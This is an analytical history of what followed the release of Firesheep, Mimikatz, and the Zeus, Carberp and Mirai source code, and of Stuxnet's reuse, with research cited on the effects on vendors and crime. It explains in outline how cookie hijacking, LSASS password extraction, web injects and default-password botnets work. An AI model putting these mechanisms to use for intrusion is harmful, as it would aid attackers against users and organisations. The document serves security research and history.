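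The discovery also helped defenders, because Microsoft couldn't fix a flaw it didn't know about. If Stuxnet had stayed hidden, Naikon and others could have kept using the exploit against every Windows machine, including well-maintained ones. But in early 2015 the German researcher Michael Heerklotz showed that the 2010 patch was ineffective, according to Security Affairs' *Microsoft tries to fix again LNK flaw exploited by Stuxnet*, and Microsoft issued another that March. In 2017 attackers similarly used EternalBlue on machines whose owners had not installed a patch.

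Criminals may also have borrowed ideas from Stuxnet. Roel Schouwenberg of Kaspersky said that fake and stolen certificates had become steadily more common in ordinary malware since Stuxnet's discovery, according to MIT Technology Review's *Stuxnet Tricks Copied by Computer Criminals* (2012). He gave no count, and criminals could have learned to use such certificates from news reports without looking at any code.

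### Why the sabotage code went unused

The best explanation is that Stuxnet was closely tailored to one plant. Someone could have removed the check for 33 frequency converters, but the remaining code would still have set motors to speeds chosen for the centrifuges at Natanz. To damage a waterworks, an attacker has to know which commands would do harm there, how the safety systems would react and what the operators expect to see on their screens, and Stuxnet contained none of that information.

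Gathering knowledge of the target takes more work than writing the code. Symantec estimated that the attackers needed the plant's design documents first, then a copy of its control equipment for testing, and that the work may have taken five to ten core developers six months, plus testers and managers. According to ProPublica's summary, the New York Times later reported that the United States had tested the worm on old centrifuges in Department of Energy laboratories. Someone reusing Stuxnet would have saved part of the programming but still had to do all the other work.

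Lack of profit helps explain why criminals stayed away. Sean Sullivan of the Finnish security company F-Secure told MIT Technology Review that such projects required doing everything in-house, a heavy investment that came nowhere near paying for itself. Criminals could use Zeus, by contrast, to steal from bank customers in any country. They later extorted money from industrial companies, but usually by encrypting office computers, which could stop production without the attackers having to understand the machinery. Governments didn't reuse the sabotage code either, but profit can't explain that. They had the means to write code for their own targets.

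Patches and antivirus software are the weakest explanation. Microsoft's patches closed some of the routes by which Stuxnet spread, but an attacker could have delivered the controller code with a different exploit. That code took advantage of equipment that generally accepted new instructions from any computer able to reach it, which no Windows patch could change. Antivirus companies updated their products to detect Stuxnet, but criminals routinely alter malware to avoid detection. The shortcut exploit circulated for years despite both patches and detection.

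### Later attacks on industrial systems

Since 2010 attackers have disrupted industrial equipment several times, and the published analyses describe code written for the purpose. Industroyer cut power to part of Kyiv in December 2016 by sending switching commands in the protocols that electrical substations use. Triton, discovered at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, resembled Stuxnet more closely because it altered the programs of controllers. But it targeted Schneider Electric safety controllers, which could not have run Stuxnet's Siemens code. In January 2024 attackers used FrostyGoop to interfere with the heating of about 600 apartment buildings in Lviv. Like Industroyer, it communicated with the equipment through a standard industrial protocol.

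The clearest imitation of Stuxnet was Irongate, which the security company FireEye described in 2016. Like Stuxnet, it replaced a library used by Siemens software and replayed recorded readings to the operator. It was harmless because it worked only in a simulated Siemens environment, and it was probably somebody's experiment. Fuxnet, which a Ukrainian group said it had used against a Moscow sensor network in 2024, was named after Stuxnet but worked differently, by disabling the devices that connected the sensors.

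The attackers who reused industrial attack code were its own authors. In 2022 the Russian group behind Industroyer attacked a Ukrainian power company with a revised version of that malware. Other intruders needed no special code. In 2023 a group linked to Iran took over controllers at American water utilities by using factory passwords that had not been changed.

Someone could have copied Stuxnet without the public learning of it, since the original ran for at least a year before anyone reported it, and companies do not always disclose what they find in their control systems. It is also unclear how much the later attackers were following Stuxnet's example. Hayden thought it had made such attacks seem acceptable to other governments. But the basic idea was public before the worm was. In 2007, American television showed a test in which a government laboratory wrecked a large generator by sending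 it commands over a network.

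## Firesheep and Mimikatz as pressure on vendors, 2010–2016

Eric Butler, a software developer in Seattle, and Benjamin Delpy, a French programmer, published attack tools to get companies to fix weaknesses they had left alone. Butler's Firesheep, released in 2010, let users take over strangers' accounts on websites such as Facebook. Delpy's Mimikatz, released in 2011, extracts passwords from the memory of a Windows computer. The companies eventually made most of the changes the two men wanted, though some were already planning to, and attackers used Mimikatz for years in the meantime.

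### How Firesheep took over accounts

In 2010 most large websites encrypted only the login step. After checking the password, the site sent the browser a session cookie, a short piece of text that the browser returned with every later request so that the user did not have to log in again. Those requests usually travelled over unencrypted HTTP instead of HTTPS, so any computer in range on an open Wi-Fi network could read them. Someone who copied the cookie could send it to the site, which would treat the sender as the account's owner. The attacker did not need the password, and people on the network could not detect that someone was using Firesheep (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2010).

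Users could do little to protect themselves. When they opened a news page with a Facebook "Like" button, their browser sent Facebook's cookie as it fetched the button, according to *Firesheep, a day later*, a post Butler wrote partly with Ian Gallagher, the security consultant who presented the tool with him. Logging out often didn't help, because Twitter, Amazon and several other sites deleted the cookie from the browser but still accepted stolen copies.

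Security specialists had known about the problem for years, and others had already published tools that exploited it: Ferret and Hamster in 2007, Cookie Monster in 2008 and FBController, which targeted Facebook, in 2009. Butler thought very little had changed after any of them. He may have been slightly unfair to the earlier authors, since Gmail began to offer full encryption in 2008, but most large sites carried on as before.

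Firesheep, an add-on for the Firefox browser, was much easier to use. It listed the accounts it detected nearby, and users could open one by double-clicking it. Butler and Gallagher released it on October 24, 2010, at ToorCon, a hacker conference in San Diego. People downloaded it more than 129,000 times in just over a day. The count passed 300,000 within days and reached 571,600 a week after that, according to a podcast transcript from the software company GRC. By December 9 it stood at 919,997, Butler and Gallagher (2010) reported in *Firesheep*.

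Nobody seems to have counted the victims. Many people must have downloaded the add-on out of curiosity or to test their own accounts, so there could have been far fewer hijacked accounts than downloads. Another developer soon released Idiocy, which automatically took over any Twitter account it spotted and posted a warning from it. Butler reported in *Firesheep, a week later* that he had found fewer than a dozen such tweets, though that is little evidence of how many people used Firesheep quietly. Antivirus companies began to detect the add-on, but this did little for victims because the program ran on the attacker's computer.

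*Gathering session cookies with Firesheep* (Edge, 2010) describes how some critics objected to the release on ethical grounds. Butler answered that websites had a responsibility to protect the people who depended on them and had ignored it for too long. He said the tool would truly succeed when it no longer worked.

### How fast websites encrypted, and what they had already planned

The clearest evidence that Firesheep caused a repair comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitHub's *Sidejack Prevention*, a post from the week of the release, named the add-on as the reason for a new cookie that browsers would send only over encrypted connections. About a week later GitHub encrypted every page. This change at first exposed the session cookie again, according to Netcraft's *GitHub moves to SSL but remains Firesheepable*, but GitHub soon fixed the mistake. Three weeks after the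 release, Butler and Gallagher's *Firesheep, three weeks later* listed GitHub, Slicehost, Dropbox and Pivotal Tracker as services that had acted. Firesheep recognised about 25 sites, so most of them had not yet done anything.

The biggest services moved more slowly, usually offering full encryption as an option before making it the default.

| Service | Full encryption as an option | Full encryption by default |
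|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 2008 | January 2010 |
| Hotmail | November 2010 | Still optional in July 2011 |
| Facebook | January 2011 | November 2012 to July 2013 |
| Twitter | March 2011 | February 2012 |

Google can't have been responding to Firesheep, because it had switched Gmail to full encryption nine months earlier. *Hotmail adds full-session SSL for more secure webmail* (2010) reports that Microsoft had announced in June 2010 that full encryption was coming to Hotmail. Pressure may have brought the date forward a little. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft promises fix to Hotmail security this month* (2010) reports that a writer asked Microsoft in early November about the failing grade he had given Hotmail for security. Microsoft promised to add the feature that month, and did so on November 9.

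Facebook told Forbes soon after Firesheep's release that it had been testing encryption across the site and hoped to offer it as an option "in the coming months", according to Adweek's *Facebook Admits it Can't Yet Protect Users from Firesheep*. Facebook began offering the option on January 26, 2011, three months after the release. That would have been quick for a site of that size starting from nothing, which makes the claim of earlier testing more plausible, although a company facing bad publicity has a reason to say that work was already under way.

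Events in Tunisia also pushed Facebook toward HTTPS in those months. In early January its security team concluded that the country's internet providers were running code that recorded people's passwords during the uprising against President Ben Ali, according to an account from The Atlantic quoted in al-bab's *Tunisia and Facebook* (2011). Facebook responded by sending all Tunisian traffic over HTTPS. Three weeks later it announced a worldwide HTTPS option, which eWeek's *Facebook Pushes Social Authentication, HTTPS to Bolster Security* linked to that response. Firesheep therefore probably accelerated the worldwide option by some months at most.

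Facebook hoped to make encryption the default by the end of 2011, according to Softpedia's *Facebook to Have Default HTTPS by the End of the Year Hopefully*, but took until July 2013. Facebook's *Secure browsing by default* (2013) explains the delay. Browsers won't properly display unencrypted material inside an encrypted page, so every outside company whose application ran inside Facebook had to upgrade too, and Facebook gave them 150 days. Encryption also required extra exchanges between the browser and the server before a page could load, which added about 40 milliseconds for a user in Vancouver and up to 600 for one in Jakarta, so Facebook installed equipment closer to its users. Some mobile phones and phone networks could not handle HTTPS at all. Embarrassment could make Facebook prioritize this work, but Facebook still had to solve these problems.

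Twitter's response fits Butler's argument better. Twitter (2011) recommended its new "Always use HTTPS" option particularly for people on unsecured Wi-Fi, the situation Firesheep exploited. The option came after Facebook's and after "intensified criticism" of Twitter for not encrypting everything, according to Dark Reading's *New 'Always use HTTPS' setting the next step toward default HTTPS* (2011). Eleven months later, Twitter made HTTPS the default.

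### Why Windows kept passwords in memory

Delpy targeted the Windows feature that lets an office employee type a password once and then open files and email on other machines without typing it again. To make this possible, a part of Windows called LSASS keeps the user's credentials in memory. For some login methods, LSASS needs only a hash, which is a scrambled value calculated from the password, or a temporary ticket from a central server.

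WDigest, a login method included in Windows since XP, required the password itself. The server sends a random value and the name of its user database, and the employee's computer combines both with the password to calculate its reply. Because the name can differ from server to server, Windows could not calculate the reply in advance and discard the password. CIO's *What is Mimikatz?* explains that Windows encrypted the stored password but also kept the key in memory. A program running with administrator rights could read both, and Mimikatz did.

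An attacker with those rights already controls the computer, so the danger was to the rest of the network. If a member of the IT staff had logged in to repair the machine, the attacker could recover that person's password and use it on hundreds of other computers.

Before Mimikatz, public tools could already copy password hashes from memory, and researchers had shown in the 1990s that some Windows services would accept a stolen hash in place of a password. The password itself was more useful because it also worked on services that did not accept a hash and on any other account where the victim had reused it.

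### What Microsoft told Delpy, and what it changed

Delpy told a security meeting in Toulouse that he wrote Mimikatz to learn the programming language C. Delpy (2015) added in *mimikatz* that security officers hated it. He reported the WDigest problem to Microsoft in 2011. By his account, the company replied that this was not a real flaw because an attacker would already need control of the machine. That definition of a flaw was defensible, but it left out what the attacker could do next. Delpy published Mimikatz in May 2011, at first only as a compiled program.

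He released the source code the following year, after alarming experiences in Moscow, where he had gone to speak about the tool. He found a stranger typing on his laptop in his hotel room, and after a talk in 2012 another man demanded a copy on a USB drive, according to SecurityWeek. Delpy reasoned that if spies were going to have Mimikatz, defenders should be able to study it. The release also let other programmers build it into their own tools, and Metasploit and PowerShell Empire both came to include versions of it.

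Microsoft's main changes came in three stages:

- **October 2013.** Windows 8.1 stopped keeping the password for WDigest unless someone turned that feature on. CIO dates the new default to Windows 10, two years later, but Windows 8.1 already had it. Administrators could also choose to block ordinary programs from reading the memory of LSASS.
- **May 2014.** An update brought the WDigest change to Windows 7 and other older versions. Installing it was not enough, as Praetorian's *Mitigating Mimikatz WDigest Cleartext Credential Theft* pointed out, because an administrator also had to change a setting.
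- **2015.** The business edition of Windows 10 introduced Credential Guard, an optional feature that keeps hashes and tickets in an isolated area that even an administrator's programs can't read directly.

The first fix came almost two and a half years after publication. It was incomplete because an attacker with administrator rights could turn WDigest storage back on and wait for the next person to log in.

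Delpy probably deserves a good share of the credit. The WDigest change removed exactly what Mimikatz had exposed, and Microsoft had him speak at BlueHat, its security conference. But Microsoft was also dealing with many intrusions in which attackers stole credentials, some of them with Mimikatz. The harm the tool did may have persuaded Microsoft at least as much as Delpy's demonstration.

### Who used Mimikatz before the repairs took hold

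Attackers were using Mimikatz within months of its release. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used it against DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. The intruder issued false certificates, including one for Google, which somebody used to spy on the supposedly secure Gmail connections of people in Iran. DigiNotar went bankrupt that September. The intruder had other tools and might have succeeded without Mimikatz.

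The criminal gang Carbanak, which stole from banks after 2013, used Mimikatz too. So did the attackers who broke into the German parliament's network in 2015, whom German authorities linked to Russian military intelligence. The destructive NotPetya malware of 2017 included a version of Mimikatz's technique. Its release probably helped ordinary criminals more than intelligence services, which could have written their own equivalent, especially once criminals could get Mimikatz as part of a larger framework.

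Mimikatz let defenders show managers how one infected computer could expose a whole company, and gave them a reason to stop IT staff from logging in everywhere with powerful accounts. Many defenders didn't act on it. Microsoft supported Windows 7 until January 2020, so more than eight years after Mimikatz appeared, a fully updated computer could still have been keeping readable passwords if nobody had changed the setting. In 2019 CIO magazine expected the tool to remain powerful for many years because so many old machines were still in use.

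### When publication led to repairs

Pressure worked fastest where one company could fix the whole problem itself. GitHub ran its own servers, so it could change the cookie, make everyone log in again and protect all its users within days. Facebook needed application developers and phone networks to cooperate, and a fifth of the traffic to its mobile site was still unencrypted when it declared the work finished. Microsoft could rewrite Windows but could not make companies replace old computers.

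A fix also had to reach people who had never heard of the problem. By July 2011, just over two million people had turned on Hotmail's encryption (Softpedia, 2011), less than 1 percent of a user base that Butler and Gallagher had put at more than 300 million. About 35 percent of Facebook users chose encryption before the company began turning it on for everyone, so most gained protection only from the default. The Windows 7 update had the same weakness as Hotmail's option because it relied on administrators knowing that they had to take a further step.

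Finally, the tool had to embarrass the company in front of people whose opinion mattered to it. Hamster and FBController exploited the same weakness as Firesheep, but mostly specialists used them. Journalists and ordinary users could try Firesheep in a café, and it became one of the most searched-for terms on Google in the United States. The simplicity that created this pressure also let people with no technical skill hijack accounts. Mimikatz mainly alarmed security professionals, which may be part of the reason Microsoft took longer to respond.

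Microsoft repeated the mistake despite the earlier embarrassment. In 2021, a few weeks after it launched Windows 365, a service that provides Windows computers over the internet, Delpy used Mimikatz to extract users' credentials in plain text, according to BetaNews' *Open-source tool can pull Microsoft Azure credentials from Windows 365*. As with WDigest, the attack required administrator rights. Publicity does not always lead to a quick fix. In April 2026 a researcher in a dispute with Microsoft published three tools for attacking Windows Defender, its built-in antivirus program. Mysterium VPN (2026), a company that sells privacy software, reported that criminals were using the tools from April 10, eight days after the researcher's campaign began, and that Microsoft had by then patched only one of the three flaws.

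## The Zeus source code leak, 2011–2014

Unlike Butler and Delpy, who chose to publish their tools, the author of the bank-fraud program Zeus sold his and kept the source code to himself and a few associates until it leaked in May 2011. Security companies expected a surge in bank fraud. Programmers turned the code into several new criminal products, but researchers in Delft counted fewer new Zeus botnets after the leak than before it. Their data contained few of the new products, which weakens the count as evidence against a surge.

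### What Zeus did in a victim's browser

Zeus infected Windows computers and attached itself to the web browser. Encryption protects a bank's page only until the browser decrypts it for display, so Zeus could alter the page before the customer saw it, and it also recorded what the customer typed. Security specialists call this a man-in-the-browser attack. *Why Them?*, a study by Tajalizadehkhoob, Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, describes two common uses. Criminals added fields to the login page that asked for a PIN or card details, or they displayed a false balance to hide a transfer they had already made.

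A configuration file listed the websites to target and the code, which criminals called web injects, to insert into each one. The customer wrote the file, and the builder supplied with Zeus encrypted it and produced a copy of the malware that contained the key and the file's address. Infected machines fetched the file at intervals, so the customer could add a new bank without reinfecting them. The customer therefore needed working injects for the victims' banks as well as Zeus itself.

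### From private sale to free download

Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian programmer known as Slavik, created Zeus in 2005 or 2006, according to *GameOver ZeuS* (2015), a history by Sandee, an investigator at the Dutch security company Fox-IT. In *Configuring Zeus*, Hutchings and Clayton found a 2009 advertisement that offered the builder for 3,500 euros, then about $4,400. Older versions circulated free, partly to attract buyers and partly through piracy, and Sandee writes that hundreds of people around the world were using Zeus.

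In late 2010 Bogachev announced that he would stop supporting Zeus and that the developer of SpyEye, a rival program, would take over. Sellers were offering the source code on several criminal forums by February 2011, and less than three months later all of it was online, according to Krebs on Security (2013), a site run by the American journalist Brian Krebs. Nobody has established who leaked it. A 2011 post on the site repeated a theory that the leak was deliberate, meant to create demand for web injects and other paid extras, and called the theory "not so far-fetched".

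Virus Bulletin's *Zeus source code leaked* (2011) predicted on May 10 that malware writers would very likely improve the code and that the threat could become bigger and more widespread. Other security companies expected the leak to lower the price of Zeus-related services and let in criminals who could not previously afford them.

### What programmers built from the code

The leak saved a lot of work for any programmer who wanted to add features to Zeus and sell the result. *The MalSource Dataset* counts about 62,000 lines of code in Zeus and estimates, with a formula from ordinary software engineering, that a team would need 18 months to write that much. This estimate is rough at best, since an analysis that Hutchings and Clayton cite found that one person had written most of Zeus.

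Ice IX, which Kaspersky called the first crimeware built on the leaked code, was on sale for $1,800 within about three months of the leak. It was largely Zeus with modifications, and its seller advertised protection against the trackers that researchers used to collect Zeus configuration files.

The Ramnit worm took a single feature from Zeus. The security company Trusteer found Zeus's code for altering web pages in a new version of Ramnit, which had spread widely since January 2010 and accounted for 17.3 percent of the malicious software that Symantec detected in July 2011. According to Krebs on Security, the main danger of the leak was that such additions could turn any common worm into a tool for bank fraud.

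Citadel, which was on sale by early 2012, was built on the whole Zeus program and added customer service. Licensed users could propose features on a private forum, vote on them, and file support tickets when something did not work. Its success suggests that many criminals preferred to pay for a maintained product even though they could download the underlying code for free.

KINS, another kit for stealing from bank customers, shares 37 fragments of code with Zeus, according to *The MalSource Dataset*. They average 57 lines each, or about 2,100 lines in total, a small part of either program. The comparison covered only C and C++ files and would have missed passages that KINS's programmers had substantially rewritten, so KINS probably took more from Zeus than this. Floki Bot, which appeared in 2016, and ZLoader, whose network Microsoft disrupted in 2022, also descend from the leaked code.

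### GameOver Zeus came from the original author

GameOver Zeus, the most damaging version of Zeus, does not belong on this list. It operated from September 2011 to May 2014, and investigators attributed about $100 million in losses to the group that ran it. Hutchings and Clayton name it among the programs based on the leaked code, but Sandee, who presented his findings alongside investigators from the FBI and the security company CrowdStrike, traces it to Bogachev himself.

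Sandee's evidence is stronger. Bogachev had worked closely with one gang of thieves since at least January 2009, and that gang already had its own version of Zeus, 2.1.0.X, before version 2.0.8.9 leaked. In September 2011 this private version gained a peer-to-peer network, in which infected machines pass instructions to one another, leaving no single server for the authorities to seize. The operators then sent machines infected with the old version an update that moved them to the new one, and Bogachev kept control of the key needed to send such updates. Hutchings and Clayton themselves note that the original author was believed to run GameOver, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it began as someone else's copy.

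The losses the group caused are therefore weak evidence of the leak's effects. Bogachev would have had his own code without the leak. Nor should the leak be blamed for the roughly $3 million that victims paid to CryptoLocker, a program he used to encrypt people's files for ransom. After the authorities took over the GameOver network in 2014, a simplified version appeared briefly. Sandee thought that Bogachev had probably given away the code to create a distraction.

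### Microsoft's action against Citadel, and the Carberp leak

In June 2013 Microsoft acted against more than 1,400 botnets built with Citadel, under a court order that let it send the infected machines a command to stop and restrict the internet access of those that remained infected. Critics objected that Microsoft was altering software on people's computers without their consent. Microsoft's preliminary figures suggested that the action had freed at least 1.25 million machines, an average of about 900 per botnet, so many of Citadel's customers were probably small operators. One product made from the leaked code had thus given many criminals working botnets within two years.

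The same month, the source code of Carberp, another bank-fraud kit, became public in much the same way. A team of about 20 to 25 programmers had written Carberp, and thieves had used it to steal an estimated $250 million. On June 5 a forum member offered the code to a single buyer, with bids starting at $25,000, on behalf of a developer who was short of money. By the middle of the month, people were posting links to the whole archive on several forums. It included pieces of Citadel and part of a component that loaded the malware before Windows could block it. A Ukrainian blogger compared the leak to leaking "a tank factory" rather than a weapon.

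Both leaks came within weeks or months of an offer to sell. Once a seller shares malware source code with buyers, each new holder can resell or publish it, so the price of a private copy is likely to fall quickly. That may be why malware sellers usually keep the source code and supply only a builder.

### Whether the leak increased attacks

Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues tested the prediction that attacks would increase. They used Zeus configuration files that Fox-IT had collected with honeypots from January 2009 to March 2013, by running either real copies of the malware or software that imitated it. Of the 144,625 files, 10,673 were usable. The rest were damaged, were not configuration files, could not be decrypted, or contained no web injects and so revealed no targets.

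They had no direct way to count criminals, so they counted encryption keys. Each key identified a group of infected machines controlled by one operator, and the files contained 2,131 keys. The researchers acknowledged that this measure is imperfect. One person can run several botnets, and an operator who rebuilds after a takedown gets a new key and is counted again. About 1,300 of the keys were active for only one day.

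The files targeted 2,412 website domains in total and about 600 in an average month, of which about 119 were new or had been attacked only briefly before. Most of the targets that the researchers could classify were financial companies. Fifteen percent of the domains received 90 percent of the attacks. Attackers dropped about half of all domains within four weeks, apparently after trying them and finding little to steal.

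The researchers then compared the periods before and after May 2011.

| | Botnets | Targeted domains |
|---|---|---|
| Active only before May 2011 (28 months) | 1,334 | 786 |
| Active in both periods | 87 | 949 |
| Active only after May 2011 (22 months) | 712 | 519 |

Excluding botnets active in both periods, about 48 new botnets appeared each month before the leak and 33 a month after it. The number of domains under attack at any one time did not rise either. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues concluded that lower barriers to entry do not produce more crime in this market.

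The study's largest weakness is that only a small percentage of the files came from newer variants such as Citadel. The researchers explained that many of these variants became active only during 2012, late in their data. The method may also have missed some of the variants' files, because it excluded unknown formats and Ice IX was built to frustrate collectors. If criminals were giving up Zeus for its descendants, the number of Zeus botnets would have fallen while the total stayed level or grew. This is a serious possibility because Microsoft acted against 1,400 Citadel botnets in June 2013, about twice the 712 new botnets that the study found in the 22 months after the leak. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a botnet, but the gap is large.

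The comparison also includes no estimate of what would have happened without the leak. Zeus activity was declining over the whole period, and Bogachev had withdrawn his support a few months before the leak, which would by itself have discouraged new customers. The decline could have been steeper without the leak. The study also counted botnets and targets, not victims or stolen money.

The study does show fairly well that beginners did not rush in large numbers to use the leaked version of Zeus. They had less to gain from the leak than the predictions assumed, because they could already get older versions free and were already sharing injects. The average inject appeared 27 times in the data, and successive injects for the same web address were more than 90 percent alike both before and after May 2011.

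The researchers suggested that the real limit was getting the money out. Thieves send stolen money through the accounts of money mules, people who receive it and pass it on. A security architect at a multinational bank told the researchers that his bank assumed mules were the attackers' most expensive resource. When the bank spotted a fraudulent transfer, it let the transfer proceed far enough to identify the mule before stopping the attack, so each attempt used up a mule. Sandee's description of GameOver supports this explanation. The group opened company accounts in two places on China's border with Russia to receive transfers of up to millions of dollars, planned each use of them in detail, and found them costly to set up.

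### The skills that stayed scarce

Hutchings and Clayton studied what criminals told one another about configuring Zeus. They searched about 120 cybercrime forums that authorities had seized or others had leaked, and found 65 relevant messages from nine forums, written between November 2008 and October 2012.

The messages show people struggling with tasks that source code does not make easier. Before the leak, one user had the builder and had infected a friend's computer, but could not get it to appear in his control panel. After the leak, another user reported a similar problem with the free code. His program seemed to infect a computer, but the computer never appeared in the control panel. He asked forum members to work with him and complained about the cost of "bullet-proof" hosting, servers whose owners ignore complaints from the police and security companies.

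Others sold what these users lacked. Shortly after the leak, one advertisement offered Zeus already installed on such a server, with injects, a version that antivirus products supposedly did not detect, and 1,000 infected computers. The package cost $250, including the first month, and $50 for each further month. Anyone could now get the malware for free, and almost everything else in the package was labour or infrastructure.

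Skilled criminals may have had no such trouble. People who know how to set up a botnet have little reason to ask for help in public, so the forum messages are better evidence about newcomers. Newcomers needed much more than the code, while a programmer who already had customers and servers could use it to launch a product. The main beneficiaries, those in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", were the people who went on to sell Ice IX and Citadel. Their customers benefited indirectly.

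### How often malware authors copy code

Zeus is unusually well documented. *The MalSource Dataset* searches 456 malware programs for copied passages and sorts a random sample of 100 C and C++ fragments by purpose. Forty-two did routine jobs such as handling program files or network traffic, and 41 did something specific to malware, such as infecting a machine. Nine helped the program avoid analysis, and eight were data, such as lists of common passwords.

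Most copying took place between programs written one to four years apart. Authors may have quickly picked up code that became public, but it is equally possible that one author reused his own work or that friends shared theirs. Routine code is especially hard to trace. Carberp and Rovnix, a program from 2014, share about 3,000 lines of definitions for communicating with the core of Windows, but a program dated 2004 contains the same lines, so the overlap is not good evidence that Rovnix drew on the Carberp leak. The researchers did not try to measure whether copying had become more common over time, so their work cannot show whether leaks increased it.

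In 2024 Tereszkowski-Kaminski, Dash and Suarez-Tangil, in *A Study of Malicious Source Code Reuse*, searched a much larger collection, with more than 12 million functions (self-contained blocks of code) from underground forums, GitHub, and StackOverflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. To avoid counting ordinary code as malware, they removed functions that also appeared in harmless projects and scored the rest by how many commands they shared with known malware. In a test that began with equal numbers of malicious and harmless projects, 93.1 percent of what remained was malicious. The method was much less reliable for single functions than for whole projects, so a match between two functions is weak evidence that anyone copied an attack. A match also doesn't show who copied from whom. Together the two studies establish that malware authors copy code, but neither shows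 how much of the copying depended on a leak.

### What defenders learned from the code

Defenders already understood Zeus well when its source code leaked. The security company SecureWorks had published a detailed account of it in 2010, and a researcher had released tools for decrypting its configuration files in September 2009 and May 2010. In October 2010 Microsoft added Zeus to its free malware removal tool, which cleaned almost half a million computers in the first month. Fox-IT's collection relied on keys taken from compiled copies. The source code presumably made it easier to recognise Zeus in its descendants, but no study seems to have measured that benefit.

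Carberp's archive was more useful to investigators because it contained private chats, usernames and passwords as well as code. Peter Kruse of the Danish security company CSIS said the contact details in it matched what his earlier investigations had found. Investigators got this material because the leak was careless, and a criminal who publishes code on purpose can remove such material first.

Criminals also used what defenders released. Someone posted a link to the 2010 decryption tool on one forum the day after its release, and a tutorial in Russian appeared on another four months later. The tool let users read rival thieves' configuration files and take their injects, though one complained that the result was "a complete mess". Hutchings and Clayton warned against taking this as a reason for researchers to stop publishing such tools. They thought fear of theft might even disrupt the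 forums, where members had to trust one another to share anything. The Delft researchers concluded that banks and the police should spend less effort on malware that anyone could get and more on finding the mules.

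## The Mirai source code release, 2016–2026

Mirai was a program that hijacked security cameras and home routers and used them to flood websites with traffic. Its users needed only devices to infect, and hundreds of thousands were available, whereas thieves who used Zeus needed money mules before they could profit. A surge of attacks was therefore a more reasonable prediction when Mirai's author posted its source code on September 30, 2016, than it had been for Zeus. The release quickly brought in new operators, one of whom caused a famous outage three weeks later, but it does not seem to have increased the total number of infected devices in those weeks.

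### How Mirai enlisted cameras and routers

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines at once send a target more traffic than it can handle. Mirai's makers took over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers to do this. Many of these devices came with a default password and accepted logins from anywhere through Telnet, an old service for controlling a computer remotely.

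An infected device probed random internet addresses and, when another device answered, tried ten logins picked at random from a list of 62 factory usernames and passwords. If one worked, the infected device reported the address and login to a server. A separate program then logged in, identified the type of processor and installed a matching copy of Mirai. The newly infected device shut down competing malware, closed the service Mirai had entered through, and began scanning for others while it waited for commands. Restarting the device removed the infection but left the password unchanged, so another infected device could soon reinfect it.

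An earlier malware family, BASHLITE, had also guessed default passwords, and its source code leaked in 2015, so anyone who wanted to build such a botnet in September 2016 could already get public code, though it was worse than Mirai's. BASHLITE tried six usernames and 14 passwords. Mirai's list included most of these and added many that belonged to particular consumer devices, and its scanner was much faster because it kept no record of the probes it sent.

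### Why its author published the code

Mirai came from ProTraf Solutions, a small American company that sold protection against DDoS attacks. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, the company attacked firms, particularly those that hosted Minecraft servers, then offered to stop the attacks, and it also rented attack time to others. On September 21, 2016, the botnet hit Krebs on Security with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times the average attack on that site.

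Nine days later a user named Anna-senpai posted the code on Hackforums, an English-language forum. He wrote that he had made his money and that too many people were now looking at such devices (Krebs on Security, *Source Code for IoT Botnet Mirai Released*, 2016). He claimed to have controlled as many as 380,000 devices through Telnet alone, and said the number had fallen to about 300,000 since internet providers began cleaning up after the attack on Krebs.

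This was probably only part of the reason. Anna-senpai was Paras Jha, one of ProTraf's owners. When he pleaded guilty in December 2017, he admitted that he had wanted an innocent explanation in case the police found the code on his computers. Once many people had copies, having one proved little. By his own account, the code was also losing value.

Krebs on Security predicted that new botnets would soon flood the internet with attacks. Hackett (2016) told Fortune readers in *Why a Hacker Dumped Code Behind Colossal Website-Trampling Botnet* that they could now build their own botnets.

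### How researchers measured Mirai

Antonakakis, April and colleagues presented the fullest account of what followed, *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, at the USENIX Security conference in 2017. The paper covers the seven months from August 2016 to February 2017. The team came from several American universities and from companies including Google, Akamai and Cloudflare.

"Understanding the Mirai Botnet" relied mainly on a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million internet addresses where researchers record incoming traffic without replying. Mirai's probes were easy to recognise because a field that normally holds a random number instead held the address being probed. The researchers recorded 116.2 billion such packets, whereas chance would have produced about 86. Before Mirai appeared, only three addresses had sent any.

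The probes came from 55.4 million addresses, but that number is a poor measure of the botnet's size because home connections often change address. The researchers instead counted the devices scanning at the start of each hour.

They combined this count with several other kinds of evidence:

- **Device types.** They collected the text that infected devices displayed to anyone who connected, and could identify the type or maker in about a third of cases. Most of the devices they identified were cameras, video recorders and routers.
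- **Samples.** Honeypots and VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files, supplied 1,028 distinct compiled copies. These contained 48 different password lists, with 371 passwords between them.
- **Control servers.** The samples also revealed 67 domain names of command-and-control servers. By tracing which domains had shared internet addresses, the researchers sorted the servers into 33 clusters with no infrastructure in common.
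- **Attacks.** Akamai ran a program that posed as an infected device and recorded the orders it received. Over five months it logged 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets, many of them connected with online games.

Mirai began spreading on August 1, 2016. It infected 834 devices in the first minute and about 64,500 in the first 20 hours, doubling roughly every 75 minutes. That was slower than Code Red, a 2001 worm that doubled every 37 minutes, possibly because cameras and routers have little computing power. The number of infected devices varied between 200,000 and 300,000 in September, peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November, and fell to about 100,000 by late February 2017.

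### Whether the release increased infections

Level 3, an American network operator, counted 213,000 infected devices before the release and 493,000 a few weeks after it. The telescope shows no such doubling in October, which weakens the evidence that publication more than doubled the number of infected devices.

The two counts probably measured different things. Level 3 appears to have added the devices it found in new botnets to those it had already found, so its total could include devices that had since been cleaned up or had moved between botnets. The telescope counted devices active at a given moment, which is a better guide to how much traffic attackers could send. But it recognised only scanners with Mirai's distinctive mark, so it would have missed devices whose operators had rewritten the scanner, which the release made easier. The researchers' samples suggest that most early changes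 were to password lists and other features, so the telescope is unlikely to have missed a doubling within a month.

There is also good reason to expect the total to stay level, because the original botnet had already reached a large share of the devices its passwords could open, and the new operators were competing for the same ones. Mirai removed rival malware from each device it infected. Antonakakis and colleagues sorted the control servers into 93 groups by the orders they sent, and 26 of those groups were themselves targets of Mirai attacks.

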